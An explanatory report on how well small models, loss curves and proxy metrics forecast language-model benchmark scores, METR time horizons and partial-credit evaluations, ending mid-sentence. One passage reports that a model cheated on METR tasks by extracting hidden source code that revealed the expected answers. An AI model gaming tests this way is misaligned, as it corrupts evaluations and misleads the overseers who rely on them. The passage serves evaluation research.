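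Most of the loss of predictability on ARC Challenge therefore happens before the scoring applies any cutoff. Correct-choice probability and the Brier score are both continuous, yet they follow compute much less closely than raw probability does. Like accuracy, they depend on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options. The table shows a hypothetical question with four options and three models of increasing size.

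| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of the correct option | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Raw probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Raw probability of each other option | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss on the correct option | 3.22 | 2.30 | 1.39 |
| Correct-choice probability | 50% | 37% | 56% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

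The loss falls by the same amount at each step, so a forecaster could predict it exactly for the large model. But between the small and medium models, the wrong option gains more than the correct one, and the other three scores get worse while the loss improves. A forecaster could not predict this from the trend in loss.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. A wrong option affects accuracy only when it has enough probability to compete with the correct one, so shifts among wrong options don't simply cancel out. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. This might be possible because the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But for any given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

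These correlations do not forecast either a level or a ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means only that the score rises whenever compute does, whether it climbs steadily or jumps suddenly. Accuracy is also at a disadvantage in this comparison, because it scores each question as 0 or 1. If models ordered by compute switch once from wrong to right on a question, its rank correlation can exceed 0.75 only if the switch falls within roughly the middle half of the models. This disadvantage does not affect the drop from 90% to 40%, which involves only continuous metrics.

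### Forecasting a pass rate

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of the level of a score on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its sampled programs that solve it. OpenAI fitted a power law to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, C:

−mean of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k), with α and k positive

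Taking the logarithm removes the nonlinearity that makes pass rates rise sharply. If a problem had only one correct answer, the log pass rate would be the log-likelihood of that answer, and the formula would amount to a power law for the loss.

OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. According to the report, the forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one with a published chart, and almost as accurate for the others except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, which limits what outsiders can check.

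The method fails when a model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and a single such problem makes the whole average minus infinity. As with small tests, a model with a low true pass rate can fail every attempt by chance. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. This excludes the problems that small models appear unable to solve, which matter most in the debate about emergence.

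A correct forecast of the mean log pass rate also does not determine the average pass rate. Two problems with pass rates of 50% each have a mean negative log pass rate of 0.69. If the pass rates are 98% and 2%, the average is still 50%, but the mean negative log pass rate is 1.97.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tried to avoid measured success rates of zero by sampling many more answers. Their method, PassUntil, generates answers to a question until r of them are correct. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts, which let them measure success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect.

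They then assumed that the success rate depends on the number of parameters N as

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

which makes log(−log(success rate)) a straight line against log N. To test this, they trained two series of models on different mixtures of code and text, fitted the formula to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the level of the score at 2.4 billion.

| Test | Model series | Actual score | Forecast from one curve for the whole test | Forecast from a curve for each question |
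|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1 | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval | 2 | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | 2 | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 2 | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The 0.05% deviation highlighted in the paper's abstract comes from the best of these eight forecasts. The worst, from a single curve on HumanEval, was 21% too high in relative terms. Fitting a separate curve to each question improved the forecasts on three tests but raised the error on Emoji Movie from 9% to 19%. For hard questions with too few successes, the separate curves also used the loss on the correct answer.

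This extrapolation was much shorter than OpenAI's forecast, which covered at least a 1,000-fold increase in compute. The target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and used about 2.6 times the compute, since training data grew in proportion to size.

PassUntil's estimate of the success rate, r/K, is also biased upwards when r is small. If the true rate is 1%, the estimate averages about 4.7% with r = 1 and 1.9% with r = 2. The relative bias grows as the success rate falls, so it inflates the scores of the smallest models most. Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate, but maximum-likelihood estimates can be biased. When r is at least 2, (r − 1)/(K − 1) is an unbiased estimate.

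Hu and colleagues' most relevant result for the debate about emergence comes from eight BIG-bench tasks that ask a model to continue an unusual pattern in its prompt. On five of them, performance rose faster than the standard formula allows, which they call "accelerated emergence". On one of these five, which involves dates, performance improved smoothly from the smallest model upwards, but a forecast from the small models using the formula would have been too low. On the other three tasks, at least one of the two smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

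Hu and colleagues considered whether multi-step reasoning could explain the acceleration. They proved that if every step follows the formula, the curve for success on the whole chain bends in the opposite direction, because the hardest step increasingly limits it. They suggest instead that a model has several internal mechanisms for a task, and that one that improves faster becomes dominant in larger models. A curve with two such mechanisms fitted the results better, but it also has more adjustable parameters. They did not forecast performance on these tasks, each of which had only 20 questions. PassUntil also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, because random guessing soon produces a correct answer.

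A later study used a different way around the zeros. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, forecast the level of pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They averaged this over the whole test before taking the logarithm, so a problem that no model solves does less harm:

−log(pass-at-k) = E + B/C^α, where E is a floor and B and α are positive

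One study evaluated the Pythia models on 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, then predicted the pass rate of the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, from models trained with less compute. With k (the number of attempts per problem) at 1 or 100, the forecasts were reliable only if the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the largest model's compute. The relative error in the negative logarithm of the pass rate then levelled off at about 10%, so if the true pass rate were 1%, the forecast could be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.6%.

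They also tried predicting pass-at-k from the likelihood of a reference solution instead of from compute. Although this likelihood is a flawed measure of ability, it may be a useful predictor within one model family. The fitted relation stayed stable even when they used only models trained with up to about 100,000 times less compute than the target. The forecasts were about as accurate as those from compute. However, to make one before training the larger model, a researcher would first have to predict the likelihood that model would assign to the reference solution.

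### Forecasting through the loss

A two-step forecast uses compute to predict the loss on the correct answers of a benchmark, then uses that loss to predict accuracy. A common version is

task loss = A/C^α + E

accuracy = a/(1 + exp(−k × (task loss − L₀))) + b

The second formula is an S-shaped curve. Here k is negative, so accuracy rises as the loss falls, and L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise. This approach works only if accuracy depends on the loss in the same way for small and large models.

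*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used parameters and training tokens instead of compute in the first step. It predicted the accuracy of models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, with average errors of 3.8 and 4.2 percentage points. On four benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the errors were within 2 points. Accuracy on a whole benchmark can therefore be fairly predictable even when scores on single questions follow compute poorly. Predicting accuracy directly in one step gave an average error of more than 30 points.

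*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports the opposite result for forecasts of level. Direct fits from compute to accuracy consistently beat two-step forecasts, because small errors in the predicted loss grew in the second step. In one example, an S-shaped curve fitted the known results better than a direct formula but extrapolated worse. The two studies fitted different functions, so neither shows that predicting loss first always helps or always hurts.

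The second step is very sensitive to errors in the first. Suppose accuracy can range from 25% to 100% and k is −10. If the predicted loss is too low by 0.05 near the middle of the curve, the forecast will be 72% instead of 62.5%.

The method can also fail because there is nothing to fit in the second step. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested a two-step forecast of accuracy, using loss per byte of text as the intermediate measure. Loss kept improving, but because accuracy was still at its floor, the forecast was essentially a flat line at zero, with errors of 16 to 24 points. A smooth trend in loss cannot show at what loss accuracy will start to rise. The paper then used results from the larger models to pin down the S-shaped curve relating loss to accuracy. This curve fitted well, but with enough models held out, errors in the predicted loss still led to poor forecasts.

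### How often do scaling trends break down?

Successful forecasts of a few benchmarks say little about how a typical task behaves. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and others. They asked whether the level of performance follows a simple function of the loss on a validation text:

score = a × exp(c × x) + b, where x measures the validation loss

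Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved predictably with scale. On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend, or rose along an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate.

Lourie and colleagues classified how well existing results fit a simple curve and did not measure forecasting errors, so their result does not mean that 61% of forecasts would fail. They counted an S-shaped rise as irregular, although two-step methods use a curve of that shape. A close fit also does not guarantee a good forecast, as the failed extrapolation above shows.

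The trends also depended on seemingly minor choices. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. Which collection appeared to give better performance at a given loss on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, depended on whether they measured the loss on C4 or on computer code. They also compared two research teams' results on ten shared tasks, and the trends looked different on three. On CommonsenseQA, one team's results followed a clean curve. The other team used fewer answer choices, and its models' performance changed direction as the models improved.

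*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of such methods, concludes that a careful choice of metric can reduce these irregularities but not eliminate them. It also describes a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and others, in which pre-training loss corresponded to capability across model sizes, architectures and tokenizers as long as the training data stayed the same. That fits the reversals on CoQA, which appeared when Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on different data. A loss-based forecast is therefore better supported when a developer is enlarging a model without changing the data than when choosing between datasets.

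### Ranking training datasets

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, with 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds for each. It used the small models to predict how the datasets would rank at 1 billion parameters, rather than to predict the scores themselves. It evaluated these predictions by decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs ranked correctly, which would be 50% for random guessing.

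Ranking the datasets by the benchmark accuracy of models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of pairs correctly. Eight methods that fitted scaling laws to several model sizes did no better for the same compute, seemingly because errors in the fitted curves cancelled out their advantage. Unlike a ranking at one size, these methods can in principle predict that a dataset that does worse with small models will overtake another with larger ones.

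Magnusson and colleagues then scored the small models with continuous metrics, while still ranking the large ones by accuracy. On five of the ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the average raw probability of the correct answer predicted the ranking better than accuracy did at small sizes. The total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong, worked about as well. Two other continuous metrics, correct-choice probability and the margin over the strongest wrong answer, did not have this advantage.

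Schaeffer and colleagues found the same division in their correlations. Metrics that compare the correct answer with the wrong ones behaved much like accuracy, and whether a metric was continuous mattered less. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total probability may reflect how much a model has read about a subject. For example, a dataset with more science text could make every listed answer to a science question more likely. But once the smaller models were within a factor of ten of the target's compute, accuracy and the metrics that penalise wrong answers tended to predict better than the raw probabilities.

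A metric can also rank datasets well because it is less noisy. Retraining a model of the largest size with a different seed could shift its accuracy by about two points, so smaller differences between datasets are hard to detect. Raw probability often widened the differences between datasets or reduced the noise between seeds.

On two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, small models' accuracy gave almost no information about the ranking of the large models, but scoring the small models by the probability of the correct answer raised decision accuracy to about 80%. The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks. Decision accuracy there exceeded 80% only when Magnusson and colleagues also ranked the large models by probability. On these benchmarks, the small models' scores predicted which dataset would make the reference answers more likely, but not which would lead to more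 correct answers.

### Proxies from expert solutions

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for better predictors by giving a model a complete solution and recording its predictions at each token. They used ten measures, such as the loss, the model's uncertainty, and whether the solution's next token was among the model's five most likely. Combining these with eight ways of weighting the tokens gave 80 proxy metrics. Other language models wrote the solutions in these experiments, though human experts could also write them.

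Using the DataDecide models, Patel and colleagues predicted the ranking of the same 25 datasets. Their best proxy ranked more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly with about 1/100,000 of the large model's compute. Benchmark accuracy needed more than a tenth of the large model's compute to do as well. The best proxy was top-five accuracy, weighted by how common each token is. A token counts as correct only if it is among the model's five most likely predictions, so the metric is not continuous in the model's probabilities, but averaging over many tokens gives it much finer resolution than one mark per question. This proxy was the best of 80 candidates, so one chosen in advance might do less well.

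In another test, Patel and colleagues ranked 18 existing models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six difficult reasoning benchmarks. A combination of the proxies reached an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual performance, compared with 0.54 for a single proxy and 0.36 for the loss on general web text. They held out two benchmarks at a time, but they fitted the combination on 60% of the models and evaluated it on all 18, so most of the models it was evaluated on had also been used to fit it. The test also did not forecast the performance of larger models from smaller ones.

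Patel and colleagues also predicted the level of accuracy within one training run of OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and tested them at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. Across ten benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 percentage points using the proxies, 5.9 using the loss on web text and 5.5 using compute. The proxies did best on only five of the ten. On HellaSwag, the error was 0.3 points with a proxy and 9.4 with the loss, but on ARC Easy it was 4.9 with a proxy and 0.1 with the loss. They leave open whether such curves also hold across model sizes, as a forecast from smaller models would require.

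## Why do success rates and task lengths tell different stories?

A benchmark score measures a model's success rate on tasks of a fixed length. Evaluators also measure how long a task a model can complete. Both measures can depend on the same error rate and still give different impressions of progress, because a success rate cannot exceed 100% but task length has no upper limit.

### The task-length formula

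Suppose a task has n steps, each step fails with probability ε, failures are independent, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing it is (1 − ε)^n, which is the formula for exact match with steps in place of tokens. Setting this equal to a required success rate q and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε)

When the error rate ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so the task length at a 50% success rate is about 0.69/ε. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length.

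| Error rate per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Success on 50 steps | Success on 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 61% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 138 | 45 | 78% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 95% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99.5% | 61% |

The last row has a tenth of the errors of the row above it. On the 50-step task, this improvement adds less than five percentage points to the success rate, so progress seems to be ending. On the 5,000-step task, it looks like a sudden jump. The length of task a model can complete at a given success rate grows tenfold.

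Task length is a non-linear metric. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.9% adds 8 steps to the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, while cutting it from 0.2% to 0.1% adds 347. If a model family's error rate fell by the same amount every year, its task length would grow slowly at first and then rapidly.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the formula to argue that tests of short tasks make progress look slower than it is. The task length doubles when step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5%, and doubles again when it reaches 99.75%. Small gains in accuracy can therefore be valuable, but each halving of the error rate could require far more resources than the one before.

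### When every step is easy

Sinha and colleagues also tested how long models can keep going on a task with very simple steps. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned an integer between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 and three of Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

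All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models went more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, although their first-turn accuracy hardly differed, so a single-step test would have missed most of the difference between them.

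Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The cause could have been the growing length of the text or the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

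Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors.

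This is good evidence that errors are not independent. However, self-conditioning cannot explain the short horizons in this experiment, because Sinha and colleagues count a task as failed at the first mistake. Until then, the history contains no mistakes to affect the model. The effect matters more in work that can continue after a mistake, since one mistake then raises the chance of others.

Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern, or that the model approaches each turn independently because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. Removing the earlier turns themselves also reduced the effect in models that do not reason this way.

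In another experiment, the researchers gave models many words at once to find how many they could add with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested failed beyond about six words. The table shows the results for four 2025 models that reason before answering. Its last two columns apply the constant-error formula to those results.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step | Implied success on 50 steps |
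|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.05% | 97.5% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% | 91.1% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by about 8 points on the hypothetical 50-step test and by a factor of 18 in task length. But a model can add numbers in any order, or several at a time, so each step need not depend on the one before it. Sinha and colleagues regard improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

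### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures task length in human working time instead of steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

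METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, describes the method. For most tasks, METR pays experts in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs the model several times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

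chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the curve passes 80%.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. METR compares its two-hour tasks to work a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because its experts lack the background knowledge of someone already working on a project.

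### Does a constant error rate fit METR's results?

If human time is proportional to the number of steps, the constant-error formula implies that the 50% horizon is ln(0.5) / ln(0.8) ≈ 3.1 times the 80% horizon for any ε. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of about 11. With a constant error rate and the same 50% horizon, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes.

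The fitted curve is therefore much flatter than the formula predicts. At 27 minutes, the formula predicts 94% success, while the fitted curve gives 80%. At four times the 50% horizon, the formula predicts 6% and the fitted curve gives 31%. A β of about 0.58 reproduces METR's two figures, and at that value doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by only about a third.

METR's choice of a logistic curve cannot account for most of the gap. Under a constant error rate, doubling a task's length always cuts the odds of success by at least half, so a logistic curve fitted to such data would have a β of at least 1 and a ratio of at most 4. A mistake in METR's regularisation, a technique that usually flattens a fitted curve, may also have contributed. METR corrected the mistake in March 2026, after publishing the Opus 4.5 estimate.

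The best-supported explanation is that tasks that take humans the same amount of time differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempted each task about eight times. If success depended only on length and a constant error rate, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 3% of these tasks.

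Such differences alone can produce the whole gap. Suppose Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 29 minutes on the other 40%, with a constant error rate within each group. Its overall success rate would fall to 80% on tasks of about 27 minutes and to 50% on tasks of about 4 hours 45 minutes, close to METR's figures. The same averaging makes exact match rise more gradually on a test with mixed questions.

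Faulty tasks would also widen the gap, because they limit success even on short tasks. If 15% of tasks were impossible and the rest followed the constant-error formula, the ratio would be about 9. Inaccurate human times would have a similar effect, since mixing up short and long tasks flattens the curve. For some tasks, METR relies on expert estimates or times from quality checks.

The risk of failure could also fall as a task goes on, for example if models mostly fail by misunderstanding the instructions at the start. If the risk at each step were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps already taken, the ratio would be nearly 10. Self-conditioning and long texts instead raise the risk later in the task, which would push the ratio below 3.1.

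Models can also repair their mistakes, although the formula assumes they don't. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks are "punishing". If a model repaired the same share of its mistakes on every task, ε would be lower and the horizon longer, but the ratio would still be 3.1.

These explanations have different consequences for a user. If failures are random, trying again often works. If they depend on the type of task, trying again helps little, but a user who knows which types the model can do may be able to rely on it for tasks much longer than its 80% horizon.

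The gap also makes it risky to extrapolate to higher reliability. For a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the constant-error formula gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while the flatter logistic curve gives about 7 seconds. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and faulty tasks would affect the result much more. It expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble those at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other. Two horizons can still differ by an order of magnitude when they double at the same rate.

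### Horizons above 16 hours

METR's estimates became much less certain in 2026, when models began to solve its hardest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because Opus 4.6 failed too few tasks for METR to find the limit of the model's ability.

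METR's January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, had already raised the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But METR's *February 2026 progress report* called the new suite "nearly saturated". In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos and notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

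This shortage matters more because the curve is flat. At the steepness implied by Opus 4.5's figures, raising a model's success rate on 16-hour tasks from 50% to 60% doubles its horizon from 16 to 32 hours. With only five such tasks, solving one more raises that rate by 20 percentage points. The fit also uses shorter tasks, but if a model solves nearly all of those, they provide little information about where its success rate falls to 50%.

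METR (2026) reports detecting cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and The Decoder reports that METR considered none of its estimates reliable. The range reflects different definitions of success, which a confidence interval for sampling error does not cover.

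METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Longer tasks can reduce the uncertainty at the top of the scale, but a single time horizon cannot describe a model that does well on software tasks and badly on tasks that require judgement.

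In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam makes a related criticism of forecasts that extend METR's trend. He argues that the 80% horizon on real research work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than these forecasts predict. His argument challenges applying METR's trend to everyday work more than it challenges the measurements themselves, which METR limits to self-contained tasks with clear success criteria.

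### Bounded and unbounded metrics

The choice between success rates and task lengths also affects whether cheaper models seem to be catching up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with one on a fixed budget. The fixed budget still buys more effective compute every year, because hardware and algorithms improve. After t years, the cheaper model has effective compute C₀ × a^t and the frontier model has C₀ × b^t, with b > a > 1. The same function converts effective compute into a score for both models, and the score never falls as compute rises.

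If that score has an upper bound, it must approach some limit as compute grows. Both developers' compute grows without end, so both scores approach the same limit and the gap between them shrinks to zero, however much faster the frontier developer's compute grows. Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if the gap disappears and "mighty" if it does not.

An unbounded score may or may not have a lasting gap, depending on how fast it grows with compute C. Suppose effective compute triples each year for the cheaper model and grows ninefold for the frontier model. The gap in log C then keeps growing. But the ratio of the two logarithms approaches ln 9 / ln 3 = 2, so the gap in log log C approaches ln 2, or about 0.69, and stays there. A score P(C) that grows more slowly than this has a gap that shrinks to zero. Under a technical condition that rules out irregular growth, an unbounded metric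 is meek if and only if

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

This condition is very demanding because log log C hardly grows. Raising compute from 10^25 to 10^50 operations increases log log C by only 0.69. Any score that grows as a positive power of compute, or even in proportion to the logarithm of compute, is therefore mighty.

If the error rate per step, ε, falls as a power law in compute, the length of task a model can complete grows as a power law, because that length is roughly proportional to 1/ε. The success rate on tasks of a fixed length cannot exceed 100%, so it levels off as models improve. Similarly, in chess, a cheap smartphone now beats any human as reliably as a much stronger program does, although the stronger program would still beat the phone.

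Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's data. They assume a cheaper model that matches the frontier at GPT-4 and then follows the same trend more slowly. The gap in time horizon keeps widening, while the gaps in success rate on 4-minute, 1-hour and 4-hour tasks widen and then close. The table shows the same pattern with simpler hypothetical numbers. Both models start with a 4-minute horizon, which doubles every six months for the frontier model and every year for the cheaper one. Each model's error rate is constant within a task.

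| Year | Frontier horizon | Cheaper model's horizon | Frontier success on a 1-hour task | Cheaper model's success on a 1-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 16 minutes | 52% | 7% |
| 4 | 17 hours | 1.1 hours | 96% | 52% |
| 6 | 273 hours | 4.3 hours | 99.7% | 85% |
| 8 | 4,369 hours | 17 hours | 99.98% | 96% |

By year 8, a user with one-hour tasks would notice little difference between the models, but a user who wanted to delegate months of work would need the frontier model. The cheaper model would seem to have nearly caught up to someone who tracked only the success rate, but to be falling further behind to someone who tracked only the horizon.

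Fogelson and colleagues describe their METR curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts. Their theorems concern the long run and do not give a date by which any gap will close. Even on a bounded metric, the gap can widen for years before it narrows. Frontier developers could also stop increasing their spending exponentially, which might narrow the gap in compute itself. Or they could keep new algorithms secret, which would delay the cheaper models.

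The link from compute to task length is also less certain than the mathematics. Under one commonly used scaling law, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Doubling the task length would take the same increase, so doubling it every seven months would require effective compute to grow more than 2,000-fold a year. That is implausibly fast, which suggests that a power law for pre-training loss cannot explain METR's trend on its own. Other changes, such as training models to reason before they answer, must account for much of the trend, and the formula does not guarantee that they will continue at the same pace.

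## What does partial credit show that a completion rate hides?

A completion rate is the share of attempts in which a model finishes the whole task. Like a time horizon, it is calculated from attempts that each count as either a success or a failure, so a model that makes one mistake near the end of a long task scores the same as a model that does nothing. Partial credit separates the two by scoring the parts of the task a model completed, even when the attempt fails. Edit distance similarly separates nearly correct written answers from completely wrong ones, but partial credit requires someone to decide what the parts are and how much each is worth.

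### A chain of 32 steps

Suppose a task has 32 steps, a model completes each with probability p, and the attempt ends at the first failure. The chance of completing at least k steps is p^k. Adding these chances for k from 1 to 32 gives

expected steps = p × (1 − p^32) / (1 − p)

while the chance of finishing the task is p^32.

| Success per step | Expected steps out of 32 | Full completion | Expected steps if the model could continue after a failure |
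|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 28.8 |
| 94% | 13.5 | 14% | 30.1 |
| 97% | 20.1 | 38% | 31.0 |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% | 31.7 |

Partial credit is most useful when models rarely finish. A model with 80% success per step would average 4 steps and almost never complete the task. The model in the first row averages more than twice as many steps, but it would still have a 71% chance of no completions in ten attempts. If an evaluator counted only completions, both models would usually score zero.

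Expected steps is not linear in the success rate per step either. Between 90% and 94%, each percentage point adds about 1.2 steps. Between 97% and 99%, each point adds about 3.5, because a model that avoids an early failure also gets to attempt the later steps. The completion rate curves more sharply, with each percentage point of per-step success adding 2.6 points of completion in the lower range and 17 in the upper. Only the last column is linear, since its expected number of steps is 32 × p. Partial credit is therefore linear only if a model can continue after a mistake and the mistake does not affect its later steps.

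### A simulated corporate network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports both the completion rate and the average number of steps completed for a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

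In the idealised chain, an average of 22 steps implies a 97.6% success rate per step and full completion in 46% of attempts. An average of 16 steps implies full completion in 22%. Both models finished less often than these averages imply. With ten attempts each, chance could explain the shortfall, since a model with a 22% completion rate would record no completions about 9% of the time. Uneven difficulty across the steps would also explain it. For example, a model that always completed the first 16 steps and always failed the seventeenth would have the same average as Opus 4.6 but never finish.

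The real test also differs from the chain in what counts as a failure. AISI describes its simulated networks as sequential chains, but a model can retry a step, so it fails only if it uses up its 100 million tokens before getting past that step. Mythos's step count was still rising when it reached this limit. The networks also had no active defenders, so neither score shows that a model could attack a well-defended system.

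A completion rate based on ten attempts is very imprecise. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), AISI first reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos. If two models both had a true completion rate of 45% and made ten attempts each, their results would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself, although the newer Mythos also completed a second simulated network that no model had completed before.

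The Decoder describes an AISI chart on which GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos both averaged around 22 steps. Such averages are also noisy. In the idealised chain, some runs end early and others finish, so an average of 22 steps over ten attempts has a standard error of about 3.6 steps.

### Two scores for the same office work

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, applies both rules to 108 computer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, a model must submit an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an old report, then revise it when a new email arrives. The tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints, which the evaluators check against the final state of the computer, so a model can do the work in any order. Programs do most of the checking, and checks by language models account for less than 12% of the total score.

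*RSIAgent* (2026), which uses a later release of the benchmark, writes out the two scores. If sᵢ is the score on task i, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks,

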